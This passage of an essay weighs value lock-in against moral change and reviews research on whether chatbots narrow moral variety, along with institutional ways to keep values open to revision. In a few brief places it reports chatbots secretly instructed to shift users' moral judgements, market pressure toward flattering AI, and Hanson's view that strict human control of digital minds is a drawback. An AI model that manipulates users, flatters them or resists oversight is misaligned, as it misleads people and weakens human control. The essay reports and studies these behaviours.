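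MacAskill's comparison with Madison and Hamilton shows the problem with locking in verdicts. Madison owned slaves, and the Constitution he helped write required the return of people who escaped from slavery. An AI that faithfully applied his judgements would have kept enforcing that rule. If it had instead enforced only the procedure for amending the Constitution, Americans could in principle have abolished slavery whenever enough of them agreed.

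But a procedure can lock in a verdict too if it makes revision hard enough. Three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment to the US Constitution, so 13 states can block one even in today's union of 50. In 1860 there were 15 slave states, and the country adopted the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, only after a civil war. If an unbeatable enforcer had prevented the war and upheld the procedure, those 15 states could still be blocking abolition today, unless some of them had changed their minds. Anyone who wants to lock in a procedure therefore has to ask which past reforms it would have allowed, and when.

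### Whether some stability helps moral change

Moral innovators often need protection from the majority, and someone has to enforce it. A right to criticise the government gives little protection if the next government can abolish it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from ever becoming locked in. They find it plausible that an institution should resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. MacAskill calls the problem the "lock-in paradox" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), because people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in later.

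This is a strong argument for stable freedoms, especially if Buchanan and Powell are right that inclusive morality erodes when people feel threatened. It doesn't justify locking in anyone's current moral conclusions. It also depends on the institution being able to tell moral reflection from the kind of drift it should resist, and the tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose might not distinguish the two. One test is whether a less informed copy would reject the conclusions of a better informed one, and someone who had just learned a good reason to oppose slavery could fail it.

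Another reply, which Finnveden and colleagues take seriously, is that lock-in might matter less than it seems because careful thinkers would converge anyway. If reflection can discover moral facts, institutions that began with very different values might all end up acting in much the same way. Many sets of values would then be impossible to lock in, except in institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions. A society that stopped changing because it had found the right answers would lose nothing by staying as it was.

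But if moral views would eventually converge, freezing them early would be worse, because it would stop people from reaching the answers they would otherwise have agreed on. A society also could not safely infer from agreement alone that it had finished. People might agree because they had heard every argument, or because nobody had made a new one for a century. To find out which, the society would have to keep allowing objections.

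### Hanson's doubts

Hanson questions both the danger of value lock-in and the proposed remedy in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 review of MacAskill's book. He argues that immortality alone produces neither stable values nor world domination. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but people keep changing it, and it tends to stop working properly over time. Hanson also doubts that an AI's values will form a separate part that stays fixed while the rest of the AI learns. Many immortal beings could keep competing with one another, so lock-in would require one power to take over. He thinks MacAskill offers only one scenario that could achieve this, in which a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he considers it unlikely.

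Finnveden and colleagues' later work answers part of this. They propose resets and supervision because learning might change an AI's values, so they don't rely on immortality alone or assume that those values are separate from the rest of the AI. Software often fails because its surroundings change or because people alter it, and an institution could keep an exact copy of the original. Their argument also doesn't require a sudden takeover, since most of the world's powers could agree to set up a dominant institution. Whether they would agree is a political question that the technical argument doesn't settle. Even a dominant institution might not last forever. Hanson expects it to meet competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues think aliens are what would most likely end a lock-in.

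Hanson's criticism of the remedy is harder to answer. MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity stays safe and debates what is good before doing anything irreversible. It also suggests international limits to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values so far. He also thinks any central power strong enough to protect such a debate and restrain competition could itself lock in values. Values might eventually converge under free competition, but he expects them to converge much faster under a central regulator.

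MacAskill could reply that unregulated competition does not tend to favour good values, and that the winner might then lock in its own values. Both dangers are real, and nobody has good evidence on which is greater. Finnveden and colleagues concede that an institution that let values change only through voting and reflection might need some of the same procedures as one that locks in specific values. The people who set it up would have to decide in advance which changes to allow, and if they decided wrongly, those procedures would make the mistake hard to correct.

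## Whether present AI systems already narrow moral variety

Although no institution enforces a single set of values on everyone today, a population can lose moral variety without enforcement if most people learn from a few similar sources. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could become such sources. They learn to produce text from huge collections of human writing, and more than a billion people use them, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026).

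### Teachers, filters and sources of new variants

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues first set out a framework for studying how AI changes cultural evolution. They define machine culture as culture that machines generate or pass on, and argue that AI affects variation, transmission and selection at the same time.

Chatbots affect cultural transmission because people learn from them much as they learn from teachers. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which a book can't, so it may help people preserve knowledge accurately. But language models work less well for languages and communities with little written text, so a chatbot that corrects those communities' writing may make it less distinctive.

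AI also filters what people see. Recommender systems select posts and suggest whom to follow, and those designed to hold attention tend to favour emotional and moralised content. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, call AI "both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture". People filter AI in turn when they rate chatbots' answers. Developers train chatbots on these ratings, which can reward answers that please the user.

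The best example of AI as a source of new variants comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would make one time in 10,000. Professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it then improved suddenly. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and began to make moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier players. But AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because every game of Go has a winner. Moral questions have no such clear result, and chatbots get most of their moral views from human writing, so they are more likely to recombine existing views than to discover wholly new ones.

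Brinkmann and colleagues see two opposite dangers. A few dominant models could make cultures more alike, or personalised chatbots could confirm each user's existing views until people no longer share an understanding of the world. The second outcome would preserve many moral views, but few people would learn from anyone who disagreed with them.

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) warned that a language model could lock in the norms of the period its training text came from. For example, English speakers once called doctors "he" by default, and many now say "she" or "they". A model that kept repeating the older usage could make such norms harder to change.

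Language models can also overrepresent majority views. A model gives each possible next word a probability, and some systems always choose the most probable one. If 60 per cent of the relevant text supports one view and 40 per cent supports another, such a system might express the first view every time, which would be an extreme form of conformity.

Weidinger and colleagues proposed to keep updating models with newer text so that their norms would not become outdated. Developers now replace their models often, so one model's norms are less likely to last for decades. But replacing models would not break a feedback loop that Weidinger and colleagues also described, in which people pick up a model's norms and pass them on to the next model through their own writing.

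### A model of the feedback loop

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually leave populations with false beliefs that are hard to change. They examined the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real chats.

The mathematical model has *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 people, who all estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, everyone makes a noisy measurement. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with their own measurements. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

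Call λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is how much confidence returns to the AI for each unit it sends out. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, one unit comes back as 1.21 and grows to about 45 after 20 round trips. New measurements add only a constant amount of evidence at each step, so the returning confidence outweighs them, and the group becomes certain of a belief that depends heavily on its early errors. If both weights are 0.09, one unit comes back as 0.81, the returning confidence shrinks with each round trip, and the group finds the truth.

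For a chatbot with a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough. The model probably overstates the danger, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people may give less weight to a source that speaks for millions than to a few friends. People can also check facts, and some AI abilities don't come from human opinion. The model assumes that people talk only to the AI and don't realise that its report contains their own views. The formula suggests that a separate AI for each person would be less dangerous than a shared one, since with only one user the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1.

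The result concerns a quantity that has a true value, so if moral questions have no true answers, it can't show that a society would settle on a false morality. But the same double counting could still mislead people into thinking that many others had reached their view independently.

In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model play 100 people and an authority those people consulted. The authority saw everyone's opinions and summarised them, and the simulated people then revised their own. The four topics came from an online debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

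This pattern held across repeated runs with different starting opinions. However, the same language model played every person and the authority, so some of the convergence may reflect the model's biases. The simulated people also received no new evidence about the topics, so only the authority's summary could change their minds.

### What people wrote to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a hierarchy that grouped specific concepts into broader clusters. Most of their tests used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

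Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on how far up the tree one must go from two randomly chosen concepts to find a cluster that contains both. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity would be 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing any two of them always had 1,000 members. It treats "abortion" and "euthanasia" as closer than "abortion" and "taxation", while simpler measures might treat all three as equally different.

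Overall, the diversity of value-related concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4, the more capable model, but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes, or moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but neither explanation is established. When the researchers included concepts unrelated to values, diversity fell for both models.

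The researchers found stronger support for the hypothesis when they examined the dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model. They looked for a sudden change in the slope of the diversity trend on those dates, assuming that other influences change more gradually. At all three switches with enough data, the trend for value-related concepts turned downwards. The result for the last GPT-3.5 switch was less certain because it was not statistically significant on several other measures, one of which pointed slightly upwards.

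Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, controlling for user, date, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity were lower after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. On the main measure, a result at least this strong would arise by chance 7 per cent of the time.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, since something else may have changed at about the same time. Even if the new versions caused the declines, the feedback loop might not be the reason. A new version may also write differently or be better at different tasks, and people may change what they ask for as a result. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign people to models that had learned from recent users or to otherwise similar models that hadn't.

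The measure also counts which subjects people raise, not their positions on them. Two people who ask about abortion count as similar even if one wants to ban it and the other wants to make it free. A fall in diversity could therefore mean people were discussing fewer moral questions while disagreeing about them as much as ever.

### Better results for each person, slower progress for the group

Loss of variety could matter even if AI makes each person's work better. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, examine this with Henrich's model. In that model, average skill rises only if learners' results vary enough for a few to surpass the person they copied. The paper distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute and leave most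 of the work to it.

They assume that AI reduces both *a*, the amount by which learners typically fall short, and *b*, the spread of their results. In the main comparison, using AI as a complement cuts *a* by 20 per cent and *b* by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute halves both. The table applies these figures to the earlier example of 1,000 learners, with *a* at 7 and *b* at 1.

| How everyone uses AI | Average learner's distance below the person copied | Change in average skill per generation |
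|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6.4 | +0.5 |
| As a complement | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| As a substitute | 3.2 | +0.2 |

Using AI as a substitute helps the individual learner most but produces the slowest progress, because hardly anyone does much better than average. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, groups that used AI as a substitute did better at first, but groups that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations.

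People in the simulations copy whoever is doing well now, so substitution takes over when everyone mixes freely. Complementary use can prevail if people mostly copy members of their own group, because a group that keeps its variety then has time to outperform the others. Complementary use prevailed in one simulation when 85 per cent of encounters were within groups, but in another set of runs it required more than 90 per cent.

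The ranking depends on the assumed cuts, and the evidence for those is only indirect. If a skill is too hard for the population to sustain, substitution can slow its loss. For the harder skill in the earlier example, with *a* at 9, substitution would reduce the decline from 1.5 to 0.8 per generation.

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) add the possibility that AI gets worse as more people use it. Model collapse is the deterioration that can occur when developers train a model on the output of earlier models. Rare material tends to disappear first, so the output becomes less varied and less accurate.

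In their model, people work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do the work, leave it to AI or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but the benefit of its work falls as more people use it. In one example, each person in a human pair receives a benefit of 4.5 and puts in effort worth 2, for a net benefit of 2.5. The first person to use AI puts in only 1.5 and nets 3, so others follow. The population settles when half of it uses AI, and everyone then nets 2.25, less than before AI arrived.

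Baumann and colleagues prove that this loss always occurs when a task is worth doing without AI and AI deteriorates enough that some people keep doing the work themselves. Those people then get the same payoff as people who use AI, but they are worse off than before because they put in the same effort while some of their partners contribute poorer work. AI makes people better off when it does tasks that nobody would otherwise bother with. The harm could spread if people who get used to AI for routine summaries also use it for journalism or poetry.

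AI may not get worse with use. Models have become much more capable while their use has grown, so other improvements have so far outweighed any damage from machine-written training text. But more capable models don't necessarily produce more varied output.

Zhong and colleagues model a skill on which everyone can be ranked, and Baumann and colleagues model the benefits of joint work. Neither study measures morals. The closest moral parallel is probably public argument. If most people let AI write their sermons, speeches and letters to newspapers, the average quality might rise while unusual arguments became rarer. But the models can't show how much rarer they would become, or whether the lost arguments would have been good.

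### Whether AI advice makes moral judgements more alike

Chatbots can change people's moral judgements, at least for a few weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) programmed one chatbot to argue from deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and another from utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on overall well-being. In their first experiment, 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two chatbots.

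Afterwards, the people who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination than the others, so the average person in that group scored higher than about 82 per cent of the other group. The utilitarian chatbot's users scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

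In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues also asked 274 people about 11 new policies, ranging from abortion freedom to compulsory military service. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological inclination, and people with a stronger inclination were less willing to vote for any of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. The researchers think that people who focus on avoiding wrongdoing prefer to leave existing policies alone. If so, a widely used chatbot that stressed rules could slow moral change without favouring the left or the right.

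Other experiments point the same way:

- In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their judgements. The shifts ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations and had grown to between 1.04 and 2.07 two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot had no effect.
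- In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people saw answers to moral dilemmas that went against generally accepted norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced people about as much as a human majority did.
- *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five affected people's judgements even when ChatGPT gave no reasons.

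These experiments measured whether chatbots shift people's judgements, not whether they make those judgements more alike. Suppose half of a population rates the acceptability of some act at 30 out of 100 and the other half rates it at 70. If a chatbot raises every rating by 5 points, the halves are still 40 points apart. If it instead moves everyone a fifth of the way towards 60, the halves end up at 36 and 68, which are 32 points apart. In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, the two groups began with similar inclinations and ended further apart because they had talked to different chatbots. A population that used only one of those chatbots might have moved together.

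Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, come closer to testing for narrowing. They gave 1,500 people AI advice in 30 decision problems. The advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, even though it was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to support what each person already favoured. People seem to have allowed for some flattery and still learned something from the advice. But the experiment concerned economic choices, and people may treat advice about their moral convictions differently.

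There is more evidence of narrowing in what people write. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. People who relied on it heavily wrote very similar essays, and 68.9 per cent more of their essays were neutral than in the group without AI. People who used it lightly, for example to look up information, wrote essays as varied as those of people without AI. The researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how heavily to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

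A further test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT was released. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many different directions, but all three models changed them in much the same direction. Some essays reached a different conclusion even when the researchers had asked the model only to correct the grammar. Readers of the revised essays would see less disagreement than there was among the students, and anyone who learned moral views from such writing would have fewer to choose from.

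AI can also make different cultures' writing more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which Indian participants' essays on subjects such as food became more like those of American participants when the Indian participants wrote with language models. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), individual work improved when people worked with the same AI, but the work became less varied as more people used it. More varied AI helpers preserved more of the variety.

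Other studies have found no narrowing. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas had raised the average similarity score of people's short stories from about 90.0 to between 90.7 and 90.8. The new study used ideas from AI systems playing varied characters and found no significant increase. It had only 97 stories, so it could have missed a small increase, but its result fits poorly with an increase as large as the original.

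*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) looked at 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became 18.9 per cent more varied on a measure that adjusts for length. Authors shared more four-word phrases from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous decade, but the increase began before they could have used chatbots, and it had disappeared by 2026. These findings are a useful check on laboratory results because they come from published work. But the range of arguments in a field could still narrow while its vocabulary becomes more varied.

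Together, the experiments make it plausible that widespread use of similar chatbots narrows moral variety. A direct test would need to follow a population's moral judgements through months of ordinary use, which none of the experiments did.

### Who decides what the models value

Developers now write down many of the values they want their models to follow. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Both companies have asked members of the public for their views, but the companies decide what goes into the documents and when to change them.

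Anthropic and OpenAI both leave room for moral disagreement in the documents that guide their models. Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't commit Claude to one ethical theory. The company asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility suited to open scientific questions, and expects to revise the document as its understanding improves. OpenAI's Model Spec directs models to present several perspectives on many contested questions. But a document can't guarantee how a model behaves, and Brinkmann and colleagues point out that developers need ways to check which values a model has learned.

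Because of these revisions, the values of present AI systems can still change. A company could correct a moral error in its next model within months, whereas a human generation takes decades to replace. It could also spread a new error to hundreds of millions of people just as quickly.

Frequent replacement also does little to increase the number of independent sources. Suppose three developers supply 40, 40 and 20 per cent of chatbot conversations, and each replaces its model every six months. Over ten years, people would talk to 60 models. But the formula for effective population size gives only about 2.8 effective sources at any one time, and each new model would probably share most of its values with the one it replaced.

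People also learn their values from parents, friends, books and churches. If chatbots supplied a tenth of everyone's moral learning, and the other sources were so varied that two people hardly ever shared one, the effective number of sources would be about 280. If chatbots supplied half, it would be about 11. The effect of present AI systems on moral variety therefore depends heavily on chatbots' share of moral learning, which nobody has yet measured well.

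## Arrangements that could keep values stable and open to change

A society's transmission regime is the set of arrangements that determines who passes values to whom, how accurately, how free people are to differ, and how values can be revised. How much people learn from chatbots is one part of it. A society could freeze all its values, or it could let any majority change any of them at any time. Real societies fall between these extremes, and they have found several ways to protect values without ending moral change.

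### A small protected core

Germany protects some values more strongly than others. A simple majority in parliament can change most ordinary laws. Amending the constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, requires two-thirds of both chambers, and parliament has done so more than sixty times. No majority may remove the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. The drafters remembered that in 1933, after the arrest of Communist deputies, a two-thirds vote in parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws.

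In the toy model of drifting norms, freezing a norm worked only if the norm started out right and stayed right, which supports protecting some norms more than others.

Hanson's *Moral Compromise*, on Overcoming Bias, gives a reason to protect only a few norms. He had lectured on cultural drift to 75 teenagers, many of whom expressed horror at the idea of encouraging groups to deviate from current morals on war, slavery or gender equality. He compared a culture in decline to a team that keeps losing to its rivals. The team can refuse to change one or two things without hurting its chances much, but each further refusal lowers them. Suppose each protected norm has a 5 per cent chance of being a serious mistake. The chance that all of them are sound is 90 per cent with two protected norms but only 36 per cent with twenty.

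The US Constitution originally contained a serious mistake. Until 1808, it barred Congress from banning the import of slaves and prohibited any amendment that would have changed this. Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Without an expiry date, the clause could have protected the trade for much longer.

One way to avoid such mistakes is to protect only general principles. An article in the magazine Prospect recommends "meta-values" instead of positions on particular issues. These are dispositions, such as reflection and empathy, that help a society keep exploring moral questions. But general principles give considerable power to the people who interpret them. In 1975 Germany's Constitutional Court relied partly on human dignity to strike down a law that had legalised abortion in the first twelve weeks. In 1993 it accepted that abortion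 after counselling could go unpunished, although the protected words had not changed.

### Communities that people can leave

A country can also let communities live by different rules while they exchange ideas and members. Partly separated groups did better than fully connected ones in an experiment on invention, though nobody has shown the same for morals. A right to leave limits how badly a community can treat its members, and if many people keep leaving, outsiders can see that something may be wrong.

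This check works only if people can realistically use it. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes without finding out what most of the children wanted. An Amish adult may legally leave, but has less schooling than other Americans and may lose contact with family. If few people leave such a community, they may be content, or leaving may be too hard.

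The communities also need protection from one another. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* criticises MacAskill for neglecting the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse. The criticism is fair to any plan that relies on variety, since a large neighbour can absorb a small community without refuting its arguments. But the authority that protects small communities must also decide which of their customs are too harmful to allow, so this arrangement needs a protected core too.

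### Room for dissenters

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued for "experiments of living". He thought people should be free to live unusually as long as they don't harm others, partly because everyone else can then see how it turns out.

In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Elizabeth Anderson treats the aftermath of slavery as a set of such experiments. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all tried new systems of free labour, and freed people contested the terms. She argues that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have given them.

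Who interprets an experiment matters as much as who takes part. Many white observers saw freed people work shorter hours and grow food instead of sugar, and concluded that they were unfit for freedom. Anderson argues that they were feeding their families and recovering from injuries. She thinks unaccountable power distorts the moral reasoning of even well-meaning people. The French philosopher Condorcet, for example, opposed slavery but wanted to end it gradually, because he imagined that freed slaves would take violent revenge and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly. Anderson proposes letting the people affected challenge the powerful directly, through protest and resistance as well as argument.

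In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Agnes Tam doubts that this explains British abolition. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano helped to refute racist claims, but they were a small minority in a campaign of mostly white Britons. She also argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong but went along with the trade because their compatriots expected it. In her view, campaigners changed those expectations by persuading people that the trade dishonoured the nation.

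This fits Brown's account of people who disapproved of slavery but did nothing. Anderson's remedy may still be better where the powerful really are mistaken, as Condorcet was. But if Tam is right about Britain, dissenters need both the freedom to state their case and the ability to change what people expect of one another.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, measured how many dissenters that takes. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

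In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, the old name persisted, and on average only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 per cent or more, most of the other participants adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

The researchers' model explains why the change is so sudden. In it, people use whichever name has worked best with about their last 12 partners. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that most of someone's last 12 used it is about 0.07 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1.4 per cent, roughly twenty times higher. Each person who switches makes the new name more common in other people's memories, so above the threshold each switch makes the next more likely.

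Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent isn't a universal threshold. Nobody in their experiment was attached to the names, whereas people care about their morals and may refuse to change even when it would be convenient. The mechanism also doesn't favour good norms over bad ones. The researchers point out that governments could use hidden confederates online, and cite research on people the Chinese government rewards for steering discussion on social media.

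If a threshold of this kind applies to morals, the right to leave can weaken dissent. Suppose a community of 100 people has 30 committed dissenters and the threshold is 25 per cent. If ten of the dissenters leave, the other 20 make up only 22 per cent of the remaining 90, and the old norm survives.

AI agents may behave very differently from people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with populations of usually 24 agents, each population using a single language model. The agents chose letters as names, gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and usually remembered five rounds. They settled on shared names without central direction. The share of committed dissenters needed to overturn a name ranged from 2 per cent of the population with one model to 67 per cent with another. Agents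 using a third model abandoned the weaker of two names without any dissenters.

These populations also developed preferences that the researchers could not find in single agents. Agents using one model at first chose Q and M almost equally often. But an agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45 per cent. Differences like this led whole populations to favour M. Testing AI systems one at a time could therefore miss a bias that appears when many interact.

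Critics argued that the models might have been repeating what they had learned about such games from their training text. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery's team pointed to the collective biases and tipping points, which go beyond agreement on a name. That is a reasonable answer, but all four models are now more than two years old, and the agents were choosing letters, which are far simpler than morals. The most important result here is that the share of dissenters needed to change a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent. If AI agents came to take part in public debate or enforce rules, nobody could assume that the amount of dissent needed to change a human norm would also change theirs.

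### Newcomers and expiry dates

Cohort replacement can change a society's values even if few adults change their minds, but only if newcomers learn something their elders didn't teach them. A society can help by exposing children to several moral traditions and making sure that no single teacher, church or chatbot supplies most of what they learn. An institution that relies on AI could similarly train new systems on varied human sources instead of only on its previous system's output. Newcomers may also abandon good values, which is another reason to protect a small core of values.

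Expiry dates force people to reconsider rules they might otherwise leave alone. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, his estimate of the length of a generation. Governments have used the idea more selectively. In 1965 the British Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder for five years. The old law would have returned in 1970 unless both houses voted to make the change permanent, which they did in December 1969. The trial period let hesitant members support a reform they could still reverse.

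Reviews do little good if people go through them mechanically. The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. This part of the act was temporary, and Congress renewed it several times, most recently in 2006 for 25 years. But Congress kept a formula that used data from the 1960s and 1970s to choose those places. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula as out of date, and the places it had covered no longer needed approval.

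Very frequent reviews also have a drawback. Suppose that at each review people have a 2 per cent chance of dropping a good rule by mistake and a 30 per cent chance of dropping a bad one.

| Time between reviews | Chance that a good rule lasts a century | Chance that a bad rule lasts a century |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 96% | 49% |
| 20 years | 90% | 17% |
| 5 years | 67% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that people never bring back a dropped rule and that reviewers can tell good rules from bad ones. If reviewers were equally likely to drop either kind, more frequent reviews would only increase turnover.

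### Reflection and competition

MacAskill hopes that people will choose among values mainly by weighing reasons. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants a "morally exploratory world" that keeps as many options open as possible. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he calls for certain forms of free speech and for political experiments that increase cultural diversity. He thinks that reason, reflection and empathy improve moral views, and that a society's rapid growth doesn't show that it is morally superior. If some lock-in is unavoidable, he would prefer to lock in open-minded values, according to Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023).

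MacAskill's long reflection, a proposal for centuries of debate, is the most ambitious version of this idea. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, he treats it as only one possible form of "viatopia", a state from which humanity could find its way to an excellent future without knowing in advance what that future looks like.

The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast asked MacAskill whether a thousand years of reflection might be dangerous. If moral change is a random walk and people today have been lucky, further change could lose what they have gained. MacAskill replied that moral change isn't generally random, because the best arguments have some influence, but he called that influence "a weak force, unfortunately".

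Even a weak tendency for argument to improve a society's values can matter if it lasts. Suppose argument improves them by 0.1 units per generation, while everything else moves them by about one unit in a random direction. The chance that the society's values are better than at the start is 58 per cent after a century, or four generations, 74 per cent after 1,000 years, and 98 per cent after 10,000 years. A long reflection might therefore have to last thousands of years. These figures hold only if people can always undo their mistakes and no stronger force, such as fear of outsiders, steadily pushes the other way.

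In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson hopes that capitalist competition among AI systems would select among their cultures strongly enough to end drift. He observes that most people don't want markets to control much more of human life but seem more willing to let them control AI. This hope might fail if people loved AIs enough to protect them from markets, or feared them enough to force them to follow human culture.

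Hanson is less hopeful in Overcoming Bias' *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He expects stronger selection among digital minds, because people could copy them so quickly that their wages would fall to subsistence. But they would inherit their norms from human culture, and their own culture might drift just as fast relative to their faster economy. Cheap travel and communication could merge their cultures into one, though groups might also adapt to digital life in different ways. He regards strict human control of these minds as a drawback of AI safety work, because it could stop them from forming cultures of their own.

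Hanson's remedy has a more serious problem than drift. It might restore the selection that he thinks human cultures have lost, but it gives people no reason to expect that they could endorse the winning values. A commenter on the first of these posts objected that an AI culture might adapt best by cutting humans out altogether. Even without that, markets would select AI systems for what customers pay for. If customers prefer flattery to criticism, competition will produce systems that flatter, however many companies compete.

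### AI that tracks moral change

Developers could also try to make AI systems keep up with moral change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, propose "progress alignment", training AI to learn how human values change over time instead of copying the values of one moment. They collected 38 gigabytes of historical text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century. For each of the nine centuries, they trained two language models of different sizes to represent the people of that time. They measured each model's values on 19 dimensions by asking it thousands of questions, many of them about moral dilemmas.

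The researchers set three tasks. In "follow", an AI has to match the values of each century as it arrives. In "predict", it learns from the centuries so far and is scored on how close it comes to the values of later ones. In "coevolve", the AI learns from the simulated people, who then learn from the AI, and the researchers compare the result with the later course of history.

They compared AI that simply updated itself each century with AI that extrapolated. If support for a view had been 20, 30 and 45 per cent over three centuries, a straight line through the last two figures would predict 60 per cent in the next, while a curve through all three would predict 65. The table shows each approach's best score. Higher is better, but scores can only be compared within a column.

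| Approach | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update each century | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| Extrapolate a straight line | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Extrapolate a curve | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation hardly helped, even on the task designed to reward it, though the results depended on the training method. With one of the two methods, extrapolation did much better than simple updating at prediction, scoring 29.5 against 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. They acknowledge that the texts have little cultural diversity and that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The models all began as versions of Llama 3, a modern language model, so the "medieval" ones may have kept some modern views.

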